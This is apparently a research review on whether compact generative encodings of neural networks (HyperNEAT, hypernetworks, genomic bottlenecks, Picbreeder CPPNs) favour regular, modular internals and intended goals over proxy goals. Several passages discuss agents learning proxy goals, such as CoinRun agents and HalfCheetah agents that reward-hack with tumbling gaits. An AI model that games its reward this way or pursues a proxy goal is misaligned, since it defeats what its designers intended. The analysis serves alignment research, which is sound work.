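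The same pattern appeared when the networks had to control a four-legged robot rather than reproduce a list of weights. The experimenters made this task less regular by adding random errors to the commands for some of the robot's 12 joints. Averaged over all levels of error, the median fitness was 2.58 for HybrID and 1.43 for HyperNEAT. HyperNEAT could find a coordinated gait for a robot without faults but had trouble compensating for particular faulty joints.

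After the switch removes the CPPN, a single mutation can no longer change all four legs together, so Helms and Clune expected the network to lose its ability to exploit regularities in a new environment. Switching back would require finding a CPPN that produces those particular weights, which no known method does reliably. They also tried keeping the CPPN and adding to each weight it produced a correction that evolution set directly. (LoRA does the reverse, adding a generated correction to directly searched weights.) The combined method was the best at reproducing weights but no better than plain HyperNEAT on the robot. On a third problem, where the effect of one connection depended on the others, it did worse than HyperNEAT, probably because a change to the CPPN can spoil corrections that had suited its old output.

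These results suggest that searching over compressed encodings could lead an agent to learn the wrong goal, although none of the experiments tested this. Many intended goals have exceptions, such as collecting every object except the fragile ones. A search that finds the general pattern first and the exceptions slowly, if at all, might produce an agent that competently collects everything. If fragile objects were rare in training, the agent would lose little reward by collecting them. The regular goal would then be a proxy for the intended one, and a stronger preference for regularity would make the outcome worse.

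Katona, Lourenço and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing the Untapped Potential of Indirect Encoding for Neural Networks*, point out that many comparisons used variants of NEAT as the direct method. NEAT changes parameters one at a time, which works for small networks but not well for large ones. On Atari games, direct methods that change many weights together seemed to beat HyperNEAT in most cases. Some of HyperNEAT's reported advantage may therefore come from a weak baseline.

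### Learning in a Skinner box

The networks discussed so far had fixed weights once evolution finished. Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, evolved networks that keep learning, and asked whether the encoding affects what they can learn. Their experiment is more relevant to goals than the octopus arm experiment, because the networks had to use a reward signal to find out what to do.

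The task imitates a Skinner box, a cage in which an animal learns by reward and punishment which lever to press. It has four lights and four levers. Each light has one correct lever, and several lights can share the same one, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible sets of associations. A perfect learner could work out the correct lever for every light in any of these sets.

Each network had an input for every light, one for reward, one for punishment, and others for which lever it had just pressed. It began a set with random values on its changeable connections and had 90 trials. In each trial a light came on, the network chose a lever, and it received a reward or punishment. Some of its neurons were modulatory, meaning their activity controlled whether and how much other connections changed. Evolution had to find a working arrangement of these parts. A successful network typically connected the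 reward signal to a modulatory neuron, combined it with the record of the lever pressed, and used the result to strengthen or weaken the link between that lever and the light.

In each run, Tonelli and Mouret evolved networks on only a few of the 256 sets, chosen at random and kept fixed throughout. The run stopped when a network learned all of those sets perfectly, or after 4,000 generations. They then tested the best network on all 256 sets and called its success rate the general learning ability.

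They ran this with a direct encoding, a simplified version of HyperNEAT and a map-based encoding, which built the network from groups of identical neurons. The map-based encoding could connect two groups either one to one or all to all, and every connection between them had the same initial strength. The four lights could form one group and the four levers another, so the same learning rule applied to every light.

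The map-based networks generalised best. After evolving on only two sets, they learned about as well across the 256 sets as directly encoded networks that had evolved on six. Simplified HyperNEAT fell between the two, although with four sets too few of its runs reached a perfect score for a comparison. For the direct encoding, general learning ability rose roughly linearly with the number of sets.

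There are 16 possible pairings of a light with a lever, and a random set contains any given pairing with probability ¼. The chance that a pairing appears in at least one of n random sets is therefore 1 − (¾)ⁿ, which is 44% for two sets and 82% for six. A direct network that evolved on six sets had encountered most of the pairings, so it might have done well simply because evolution had equipped it to learn those pairings one by one. A map-based network that evolved on two sets had never encountered about nine of the 16, so its success with them must come from a rule that works for pairings in general.

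In terms of goals, this can be read as the map-based networks learning to do whatever brings reward, while the direct networks kept responses that fitted the sets they had seen. The two would earn the same score during evolution. A network evolved on a single set, for example, could have the four correct answers wired in and ignore the reward signal. With two sets, it would need the signal only to tell which set it was in. On this reading, "follow the reward" is the intended goal, "press the levers that used to be right" is the proxy, and the more regular encoding favoured the intended goal.

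Tonelli and Mouret claim, more narrowly, that a bias toward regularity favours networks that apply the same learning rule to whole groups of inputs over networks tuned to the tested cases. They measured learning ability, and a low score could have more than one cause. A network with a habit would keep pressing the lever that had been right in the sets used during its evolution. A network whose learning mechanism failed for an unfamiliar pairing might press levers at random, which would be a failure of competence, not evidence of a different goal. Wrong answers that fell mostly on levers rewarded during evolution would support the habit explanation, while evenly spread ones would weaken it. The published results report only how often the networks were right.

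To find out whether regularity explained the difference, Tonelli and Mouret counted each network's automorphisms, the ways of swapping its neurons that leave the pattern of connections unchanged. A network with no symmetry has one, since leaving everything in place counts. One in which the same small circuit appears four times has at least 4! = 24. All the map-based networks had some symmetry, as did 80 to 100% of those from simplified HyperNEAT. Among direct networks the share rose from 20% with one evolutionary set to between 60 and 70% with more than six. Within the direct encoding, too, the symmetrical networks learned better than the others. (Using more sets raised both symmetry and learning ability, which may account for part of that link.)

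Symmetry was neither necessary nor sufficient for learning well. The best directly searched network evolved on six sets learned well with few automorphisms, apparently because a single modulatory neuron controlled all its changeable connections. One network from simplified HyperNEAT, evolved on a single set, was quite regular but still learned poorly. Tonelli and Mouret explain that its regularities could be in the wrong place. For instance, a circuit repeated across the levers would not help the network learn about the lights.

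The Skinner box is highly symmetrical, since renaming the lights or the levers turns one set into another, and the map-based encoding has the same symmetry. If one light were different, say because its lever never changed, a network with a fixed habit for that light would do better, and the encoding that did best here would have trouble expressing that habit. Tonelli and Mouret also infer that a direct encoding would catch up if evolution rewarded regularity as an additional objective, and that a generative encoding without a bias toward regularity would not help. If they are right, the benefit comes from biasing the search toward a certain kind of network, and a small generator is only one way to do that.

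### Training for adaptability

Hypernetworks allow a similar comparison using ordinary gradient descent. Katona and colleagues gave the hypernetwork and the direct encoding nearly the same number of searchable parameters for the same network, so the compression ratio was close to one. Any difference would come from how the parameters map to weights.

They trained both in two ways. One was ordinary training to recognise items of clothing, in the FashionMNIST dataset. The other was a method called MAML, which looks for starting parameters from which a small amount of further training is enough to learn a new task. Each time, MAML takes a training step on a few examples, measures the loss after the step on other examples from the same task, and adjusts the starting parameters to reduce that later loss. The tasks came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.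 The network saw one example each of five unfamiliar characters and had to recognise further examples of them. This table gives the median accuracies on test images:

| Searchable parameters | Clothing, direct | Clothing, hypernetwork | New characters, direct | New characters, hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 26,000 | 87.23% | 87.18% | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| about 52,000 | 88.40% | 88.17% | 77.5% | 80.6% |
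| about 108,000 | 89.03% | 88.62% | 81.8% | 83.9% |
| about 246,000 | 89.37% | 89.04% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

In ordinary training the hypernetwork was slightly worse at every size. With MAML it was better, except in the largest network, which had two extra layers that the hypernetwork did not generate. The differences were statistically significant for the two middle sizes.

Katona and colleagues attribute the reversal to the generator favouring some directions of weight change over others. Ordinary training rewards only current accuracy, so nothing pushes the generator to favour directions that will be useful later, and most possible choices of direction are bad. MAML rewards adaptability directly. The explanation fits the results, but the two experiments also differ in their images and tasks, so a cleaner test would compare the two objectives on the same dataset.

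It also fits the Skinner box experiment, where evolution scored networks on what they could learn. In both cases the generative encoding helped when the search selected for adaptability. HyperNEAT doesn't explicitly select for adaptability, but Katona and colleagues note that it protects new structures from competition for a few generations, which gives networks that improve quickly time to do so.

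### Performance before training

Animals need some skills before they have had time to learn them. The human genome holds roughly 10⁹ bits, while a list of the connections in the cortex might need at least 10¹⁵, so the genome can only contain rules for wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) models this limit on what an animal can inherit, the "genomic bottleneck", with a small "genomic" network that produces the initial weights of a larger one.

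In their model, every neuron of the large network has a binary label. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, much as a CPPN does with coordinates. Each cycle of the algorithm first trains the large network on the task for a while by changing its weights directly, then trains the genomic network to reproduce those weights as closely as it can. The reproduction then replaces the large network's weights, which loses whatever the genomic network could not express. After 500 cycles, the remaining weights both work on the task and can be reproduced by the genomic network. The search is therefore partly direct, with the genomic network filtering the weights between cycles.

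For handwritten digits, a genomic network of about 2,000 parameters generated a network of 636,010, a compression ratio of 322. Before any further training, the generated network classified 94% of new digits correctly, against about 98% for a fully trained network. At a ratio of 1,038, it reached 79%. When the experimenters shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not only their typical size. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten categories, a network generated at a ratio of 92 reached 76% before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained ordinary network. With further training, it improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy.

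These networks began well because the algorithm had optimised the generator for that one task. Medvid and colleagues tested what a generator contributes without any optimisation. Each of their networks grows from a single cell, controlled by a genome of 54 numbers. The researchers drew 50,000 genomes at random and tested each grown network on balancing a pole, and 4.7% were fairly competent. They then built 11,810 random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections as the competent ones. Only 0.56% of these were competent, less than an eighth of the rate for the grown networks.

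Working controllers take up a larger share of this generator's search space than of a space of random wirings. Some of the difference may come from the weights, because the growth process makes connections between distant neurons weaker and the random networks had no such rule. Medvid and colleagues did not compare their encoding with others such as HyperNEAT, so the result does not show that the advantage comes from imitating biological growth. Evolution solved the pole task within one or two generations, so a larger share of working controllers hardly matters on a problem this easy.

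### Transfer to new tasks

Shuvaev and colleagues expected the bottleneck to keep what is useful in general and discard what is specific to one dataset. In the ordinary digit network, many neurons responded to shapes resembling particular digits, while in the generated network they looked more like detectors of edges and stripes, which should be useful for any image. But when Shuvaev and colleagues then trained the generated network to recognise clothing, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network that started with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits.

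They suspected that the digit task was too simple to require general features, so they repeated the test with CIFAR-10. The new task was to read house numbers in street photographs. Starting from the whole generated network worked as well as starting from an ordinary trained one, although the generator had 92 times fewer parameters. When they transferred only the first layer and left the rest random, the network with the generated layer reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the one with the ordinary layer. Transferring the first two layers gave a similar advantage, but transferring only the last two made learning slower than starting from scratch.

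So compression improved transfer for the early layers of a network trained on a complex task, but the late layers were still specific to the old task. Early layers detect simple visual features, and late layers use them to choose among the ten categories. If an agent has something like a goal, it probably depends more on how the network turns features into decisions than on how it detects edges, so compression helped in the part of the network that is less likely to matter for goals. However, a picture classifier is only a loose analogy for an agent.

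Transfer can also mean combining known skills. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, Fehr and Torr (2026) trained a hypernetwork that takes three examples of a puzzle and generates a small network to solve it. The puzzles come from ARC-1D, in which a hidden rule transforms one row of coloured cells into another, for instance by mirroring an object or filling a gap. The hypernetwork learned 14 such rules. It had about 10,000 parameters, more than the 1,400 in each network it generated. It still restricts the weights, because all the networks it can generate lie in a space with far fewer than 1,400 dimensions.

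Fehr and Torr found that a generated network contained a reusable function. They generated one from a single group of examples, disconnected it from the hypernetwork and gave it new rows that followed the same rule. It did almost as well on the new rows as on the row that came with its examples. The method largely failed when a task applied two familiar rules in succession, such as mirroring and then filling. The generated networks got the whole row right in at most 1.00% of cases on ten combinations that the hypernetwork had never seen, and in 9.14% of cases on single rules left out of training. They got most individual cells right in both tests (75.5% and 81.9%), but a network can get many cells right by leaving a row mostly unchanged.

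Both figures come from a version of the hypernetwork that received only the three examples. Another version also received a label naming the rule. In the experiment on combinations, it got 93.0% of rows correct on familiar rules, against 57.4% for the version without the label. It did worse on everything new, with 0.05% on combinations and 0.29% on unseen rules. The label was always reliable in training, so the hypernetwork could rely on it instead of working out the rule from the examples. Both versions used the same kind of generator, which did not prevent this. Fehr and Torr did not test a directly trained network on the same combinations, so their experiment shows a limit of one generator but does not show that a direct encoding would do better.

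### Two ways to run

Shuvaev and colleagues' most relevant result for goals comes from a reinforcement learning task called HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal moves in a vertical plane. It earns reward for moving forward quickly and loses some for using force. Ordinary networks sometimes learned to run, but more often they learned odd gaits, such as tumbling on the head or flipping over and sliding on the back, which earned about as much reward as running. When a genomic network with 4.9 times fewer parameters supplied the initial weights, the agents ran conventionally from the start and the odd gaits did not appear.

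Shuvaev and colleagues then increased gravity by 50%. The compressed network did badly at first but recovered within several hundred episodes. An ordinary trained network learned much more slowly. The researchers attribute this to its gait of sliding and tumbling, which did not work well under stronger gravity, so the agent had to unlearn it first.

They call the odd gaits reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. It is less clear that the agents had different goals. The reward was for forward speed, and tumbling and running are two ways of achieving it, so the goal "move forward fast" explains both equally well. If the designers wanted a natural gait, the reward left that out, so this would not be goal misgeneralisation either.

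The experiment is still relevant because it has the structure the description-length account requires. Two solutions earned nearly the same reward, and the agents with the compact generator adopted the one that adapted better to a change in the environment. A regular gait may well have a shorter description than a sequence of tumbles, but nobody measured the lengths.

The cause is also uncertain. The observation about gaits is qualitative, and the learning curves come from four training runs. The compressed agents also differed from the others in more than generator size, because they had gone through many cycles of training followed by imperfect reproduction of their weights. These cycles repeatedly disturb the network, which might by itself eliminate gaits that depend on precise timing. One could test whether compression was responsible by running the same cycles with a generator large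 enough to reproduce the weights almost exactly, and again with random disturbances the same size as the small generator's errors.

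## Do compact encodings make networks modular?

If an agent's network stored what it knows about the world in one part and what it wants in another, a developer could inspect the second part to see which goal the agent had learned, and replace a proxy goal without disturbing the agent's skills. *Investigating the evolution of modularity in neural networks*, a thesis from Stellenbosch University, makes the related argument that people can understand a network more easily if its internal representations fall into subnetworks that match parts of the task.

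We can hope that goals are separated in this way, but we need evidence. In the CoinRun agents, for example, the actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin, so a developer who inspected only one of them would have got an incomplete answer about the agents' goals.

Compact encodings produce regularity, because a short description has to reuse its pieces, but the hope that they will help depends on modularity. A network can have either property without the other. For example, a network of 100 neurons, each connected to all the others with a weight of 0.3, can be described completely in one sentence, yet it has no separate parts. If the neurons are instead split into two groups of 50, with no connections between the groups and an arbitrary weight on each remaining connection, the network is completely modular, but its shortest description is essentially a list of its 4,900 weights.

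### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modules without a generative encoding, by having evolution change each connection individually. Their networks had an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both sides contained a pattern that counted as an object. In one condition, evolution selected for accuracy alone. In the other, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The cost affected selection only 25% of the time, so accuracy mattered more.

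They measured modularity with a standard score called Q. A program searches for the best way to divide the network into groups, and Q is the share of connections inside those groups minus the share expected from random wiring. For example, suppose a network has two groups of four nodes, with every possible connection inside each group and one connection between them. Of the 13 connections, 12 (92%) are inside a group, while random wiring would put about 50% there, so Q is about 0.42. The networks that evolved with a connection cost for 25,000 generations also had a median Q of about 0.42, compared with 0.18 for those that evolved without the cost.

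The modules often matched the structure of the task. The left and right inputs belonged to different modules in 56% of the runs with a cost and in none of the runs without one. In 39% of the runs with a cost, and none without one, the network contained one neuron that perfectly detected objects on the left and another that did so on the right. The cost also improved the median network's accuracy from 98% to 100%.

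To find out why selecting for accuracy alone does not produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks at almost every combination, including many with high costs and no clear modules. Selection for accuracy therefore does not push evolution out of the non-modular region. This resembles the choice between a proxy goal and an intended one.

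In a further test relevant to the hope about goals, the experimenters waited until the networks were perfect, then changed the question from whether there was an object on both sides to whether there was one on either side. The patterns to recognise stayed the same, and only the rule for using them changed. Networks with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. In the opposite direction, the medians were 12 and 222.5. So a network with separate parts can keep recognising the same patterns and quickly change how it uses them. However, the networks with a connection cost also had fewer connections to adjust, which may explain some of their speed, and a rule for answering a question is much simpler than a goal.

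The cost had similar effects when it counted connections and ignored their length. It even increased modularity on a task with no separate parts, though less than on the original task. A network can therefore be modular when its task is not, and its modules need not be the ones a developer wants. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that a connection cost also makes networks hierarchical, with modules inside larger modules. Networks without the cost did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

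Changing goals also cause modularity, as Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in simulations in 2005. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes the kind of change required, in which each new goal has the same sub-problems as the previous ones, as when the goal alternates between the "both sides" and "either side" questions. In Clune and colleagues' experiments, a connection cost with a constant goal produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and combining the two produced more.

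These results suggest that changing what an agent should pursue during training, while keeping the rest of its world the same, could separate its goals from its knowledge. None of these experiments tried this with an agent.

### Is a generative encoding enough?

HyperNEAT, the CPPN-based encoding, produces regular networks but did not produce modular ones by itself. Clune, Beckmann and colleagues (2010), in *Investigating whether HyperNEAT produces modular neural networks*, tested it on problems where modules should be useful. Performance improved when they imposed modules on the generated networks, but two techniques meant to encourage modularity in HyperNEAT did not produce it.

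Part of the difficulty may be that standard HyperNEAT uses one CPPN output to determine both whether a connection exists and how strong it is. In *Constraining Connectivity To Encourage Modularity In Hyperneat*, Verbancsics and Stanley (2011) gave the CPPN a separate output for whether a connection exists. Standard HyperNEAT solved a version of the retina task in at most 12% of runs. The new version solved it in up to 91%, but only when evolution started with a bias towards local connections. The choice of generator also matters. In *A novel generative encoding for evolving modular, regular and scalable networks*, Suchorzewski and Clune's generative encoding produced far more modular networks than HyperNEAT when they explicitly rewarded modularity.

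In *Evolving neural networks that are both modular and regular*, Huizinga and colleagues (2014) added the connection cost to HyperNEAT. The resulting networks were more modular, more regular and better at their tasks than those evolved without it. They also outperformed a HyperNEAT variant designed to encourage modularity. Together with the retina experiments, this indicates that the cost produces modules under either kind of encoding, while a generative encoding without such a cost may not.

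Even if a generated network has modules, changing one of them through the generator may change the others. A developer who wants to alter one module needs a change to the generator that affects only that module's weights, and a generator that reuses the same numbers everywhere may not offer one. (The developer could still save the finished weights and edit them directly.)

Huizinga, Mouret and Clune (2016) studied this problem in *Does Aligning Phenotypic and Genotypic Modularity Improve the Evolution of Neural Networks?*, using two tasks whose parts differ. In a retina task, different patterns counted as objects on each side. In the other task, a six-legged robot had to walk forwards or backwards, turn left or right, jump, or crouch, depending on which input was on. The researchers encouraged modularity in the CPPN, the generated network, or both, and performance generally improved only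 when they encouraged both. They could not establish whether the CPPN's modules had to correspond to the network's. Dividing the networks by hand in an intuitive way gave no comparable benefit on the robot task, so the search may not be able to use the parts that seem natural to a developer.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The clearest contrast between orderly and disorderly internals comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed a user 15 images, then produced 15 new variations on the ones the user chose. Users could also continue from pictures others had published. A CPPN drew each image by converting each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre into a colour. NEAT, the evolutionary method underlying HyperNEAT, changed the weights of these CPPNs and gradually added neurons and connections. One well-known result was a picture of a skull,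 which was bred over 74 generations and drawn by a CPPN with 57 connections.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a second CPPN to draw the same skull. They first rewrote the evolved network as a layered one that performed the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to match the colour of every pixel. The two networks' pictures are practically identical.

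A CPPN's only inputs are positions in the picture, so every hidden neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to recognisable features such as the eyes or mouth. The entire network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular, many have fine detail that looks nothing like a skull, and the symmetry appears only in the final layer.

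A simplified face shows how two such networks can produce the same picture. Take a strip of pixels whose position x runs from −1 to 1, with an eye at −0.5 and another at 0.5. Let b be a function that is large when its input is near zero and tiny otherwise. One network could compute

b(|x| − c), with c = 0.5

and another could compute

b(x − c₁) + b(x + c₂), with c₁ = c₂ = 0.5

Both draw the same eyes. Changing c to 0.4 moves both eyes inwards, while changing c₁ to 0.4 moves only the right one and makes the face lopsided.

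Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured when a network computes the same idea in several unconnected places, as with c₁ and c₂. They call it entangled when changing one feature also changes unrelated ones. Their ideal is a "unified factored representation", in which each idea appears once and unrelated ideas do not interfere. "Unified" is close to regularity and "factored" is close to modularity, but they judged both by eye instead of computing a score such as Q.

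They tested the difference with weight sweeps. A sweep changes one weight in small steps, keeps all the others fixed and redraws the picture at each step. In the evolved skull, sweeping one weight opened and closed the mouth, and sweeping another made one eye wink. The picture generally remained a skull. In the trained network, the sweeps distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning and usually destroyed its symmetry. (A 2018 study of canalisation, the tendency of development to resist disturbance, had already used such sweeps on Picbreeder images.)

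Kumar and colleagues chose published examples that show each network at its best but are still typical of most of its weights, and they released the complete set. They also checked whether the disorder came from looking at neurons one at a time. When they changed many weights together in random directions, the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the trained one did not. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images and when they trained ordinary ReLU networks.

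This experiment does not compare a generative encoding with a direct one, because both networks are CPPNs and both searches adjusted the CPPN's weights directly. The evolved network started small, grew gradually and followed people's changing preferences, while the trained network had a fixed layout and a fixed target. The trained network also had many more weights than the evolved network's 57 connections, because its layered layout allows connections between all the neurons in neighbouring layers. Gradient descent failed to reproduce the skull in the original, sparser layout. The experiment shows that networks with the same behaviour can have orderly or disorderly internals, but it does not isolate the cause.

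It also shows a limit of defining goals by behaviour. Every pixel of the picture was in the training data, so no test on those inputs can distinguish the two networks. Their outputs differ only after something changes their weights. If two agents had the same goal by every behavioural test but differed internally in this way, further training might affect their goals very differently.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have fractured representations. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned a single procedure for adding, or enough separate ones to cover the familiar cases, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone.

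Compression would not necessarily produce the separation that Kumar and colleagues want. They point out that the most compressed version of the skull might not allow the jaw to move or an eye to wink. For example, if the mouth and eyes were equally tall, a network could use one number for both heights, so opening the mouth would also enlarge the eyes. Similarly, a compact network trained on CoinRun might represent the coin and the wall beside it as one thing. A developer could not then separate the intended goal from the proxy by editing that part of the network.

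### How the search reached the picture

An earlier experiment kept both the encoding and the evolutionary method the same. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used Picbreeder's own software to evolve six of its images again. This time, a program selected the CPPNs whose pictures most resembled the target. Each run had a population of 150, instead of Picbreeder's 15, and up to 30,000 generations. The table gives averages over the successful runs:

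| Image | Successful runs, out of 20 | Generations, original | Generations, with target | Connections, original | Connections, with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | none succeeded | 12 | none succeeded |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | none succeeded | 75 | none succeeded |
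| Skull | 0 | 74 | none succeeded | 57 | none succeeded |

Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the images that led to the originals often looked nothing like them. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a program that selects for resemblance to a skull would discard them and instead reward small local improvements, each of which adds another piece to the network.

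The comparison favours Picbreeder because the targets were images its users had already found. The longer runs also had more time to accumulate connections, and a larger network is only indirect evidence of fracture. Still, the same kind of CPPN and the same algorithm produced compact networks in one case and bloated ones in the other, so the encoding alone does not determine the network's size.

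The order of discoveries could also explain the skull's internal symmetry. According to Kumar and colleagues, its ancestors became symmetric between generations 20 and 36, well before they looked like a skull. Later features built on neurons that were already symmetric, so they inherited the symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the finished picture and had no such stage.

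*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with AI agents in place of people. The agents were vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They chose which published images to continue from, bred them for 20 generations, published one result per session and rated one another's work. They were told to look for images that resembled familiar objects, but were given no particular target. Most of the experiments ran for 2,000 sessions.

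The agents tended to return to the same images and make many small variations on them, whereas people made larger leaps, for instance from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. Giving the agents up to 1,000 personalities made their images more varied. By one measure of variety in meaning, these collections scored 0.734, slightly above the human collection's 0.730. However, 10–20% of the images were unrecognisable noisy patterns.

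One run produced a skull, and Earle and colleagues varied the weights of the network that generated it. The picture changed smoothly and mostly remained a skull, unlike the one from the network trained by gradient descent. But no weight controlled anything as clear as opening the mouth or closing an eye. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) describes the result as intriguing evidence that open-ended evolution can produce more robust representations.

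This evidence comes from a single picture, which was considerably less refined than the human one, so a sweep had less detail to disrupt. Earle and colleagues note this difference, and also that evolution with NEAT differs from gradient descent on a fixed network. A fairer test would be to train a second network to draw the agents' own skull and compare the two networks, as Kumar and colleagues did with the human skull.

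### Rewarding regular internals

Gradient descent can also produce more orderly networks if the training objective rewards them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, introduced the "unified factored organiser", an additional network that is trained alongside the main one. It is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network minimises

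task loss + λ · reconstruction error

where λ sets how much the second term matters. The main network therefore has to do its task with internal activity that the autoencoder can compress.

In one version, the autoencoder receives a neuron's activity on all 65,536 pixels of an image and compresses it through a layer of only two numbers. Irregular patterns are hard to reconstruct from so little information. Sheppard and colleagues rescale each neuron's activity first, because otherwise the main network could reduce the reconstruction error by making all its activity weaker. They also keep the autoencoder from adapting to irregular patterns by training it only on the activity it already reconstructs best, such as the best quarter, while training the main network to reduce the error on all of it.

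They tested this on a Picbreeder butterfly. Ordinary gradient descent again produced networks with irregular internals, while the networks with an autoencoder had more neurons whose patterns shared the butterfly's symmetry. This improvement was inconsistent and depended on the random starting weights. The autoencoder networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One of them contained many neurons with similar patterns, which makes it regular but not clearly unified, since an ideal network would compute each pattern once.

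In a second experiment, a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, had to learn division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. In such tasks, networks often memorise the training problems, do badly on the others for a long time, and then fairly suddenly learn to solve them too. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, defined here as reaching 99% accuracy on the problems left out of training.

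Weight decay, which keeps weights small, already makes grokking happen sooner. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 training steps. Adding the most effective autoencoder, which compressed the network's attention weights, reduced this to 8,000, an about 12-fold speed-up. Attention weights determine how much each symbol in the problem contributes to the next stage of the computation. Without weight decay, the autoencoder reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, an about 114-fold speed-up. But two of the eight runs with the autoencoder did not generalise within four million steps, and with a different version only one of eight generalised.

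The control experiments indicate that the speed-up depends on how the autoencoder learns. When it learned from all the activity, including the irregular parts, the median run with weight decay took 38,000 steps to generalise instead of 8,000. When it kept its random starting weights, only one of eight runs generalised in time. In another version, which compressed each layer's activity on one problem at a time, even the random autoencoder made grokking two to three times faster than weight decay alone, so some of the benefit may come from any strong limit on how the network's activity can vary. Sheppard and colleagues chose the settings by trial and error, and the step counts don't include the autoencoder's extra computation.

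Memorising the answers and learning the rule both fit the training problems, so this experiment resembles a choice between two goals that earn the same reward. Compression pressure favoured the rule, which generalises, but it mainly changed how soon the network learned it, since ordinary training eventually led to the same solution. The rule was also highly regular, and an intended goal may not be.

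The method compresses the network's activity, not its weights, so the encoding remains direct. Tonelli and Mouret inferred from their Skinner box experiment that a direct encoding could catch up with a generative one if the search also rewarded regularity. These results are consistent with that inference, although neither the butterfly nor the arithmetic experiment included a generative encoding for comparison.

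None of these studies located a goal inside a network. Most of the networks answered questions about patterns, drew pictures or did arithmetic, so they had no goal to pursue. The six-legged robot came closest, but the experimenters specified its task through its inputs, so its network did not need to store a preference for any task. To show that a goal is stored separately, a study would need an agent that pursues something without being told to, and a part of its network that can be altered to change what it pursues without affecting its skills.

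## Does a small genome specify goals or the process that learns them?

Biological evolution is the best-known search over compact generators. It changes genomes, which guide the growth of brains that then learn from experience. Animals clearly pursue goals, while most networks in experiments on encodings do not. What we can learn from animals about encodings and goals depends on whether the genome specifies what an animal will want or mostly supplies reward signals and learning rules.

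### The information budget

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared the size of the human genome with the size of a list of the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the total is 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so the full list needs

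10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* puts the cortex alone at about 280 terabytes, or 400,000 times the size of the genome, which implies a genome of 700 megabytes.

The wiring estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. *Lost in translation* describes a common estimate of 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes, which allows only one bit per connection. If a neuron could connect only to its 100,000 nearest neighbors, naming a target would take 17 bits instead of 37. *Constructive connectomics* puts a naive list of a mouse brain's connections at 10 terabytes, but explains that this figure is too high because it treats the connections as arbitrary and ignores regularities in how axons grow. Still, even the lowest human estimate is more than 16,000 times the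 size of the genome.

A small animal's genome may be large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a table of all possible connections between them needs about 90,000 bits, or a few times more if it includes connection strengths, while the worm's genome could hold up to 200 million bits.

These ratios are not quite compression ratios, because the genome leaves much of the adult brain's wiring to experience and chance.

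The small size of the genome does not rule out innate goals either. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the brain's innate drives and reactions would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to write down. Five thousand lines of 50 characters would occupy 250 kilobytes, less than 0.04% of a 700-megabyte genome. The genome therefore has room for many drives, but it is harder to see how it could connect them to concepts the animal has not learned yet.

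### What an animal inherits

A genome can wire a large brain with rules that apply to many neurons at once. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to build a grid of any size. Other rules rely on marker molecules on the surfaces of neurons, which a growing axon can use to find a partner. *Constructive connectomics* describes how dividing cells form family trees whose branches express different genes. This produces gradients across the tissue, which axons follow over long distances.

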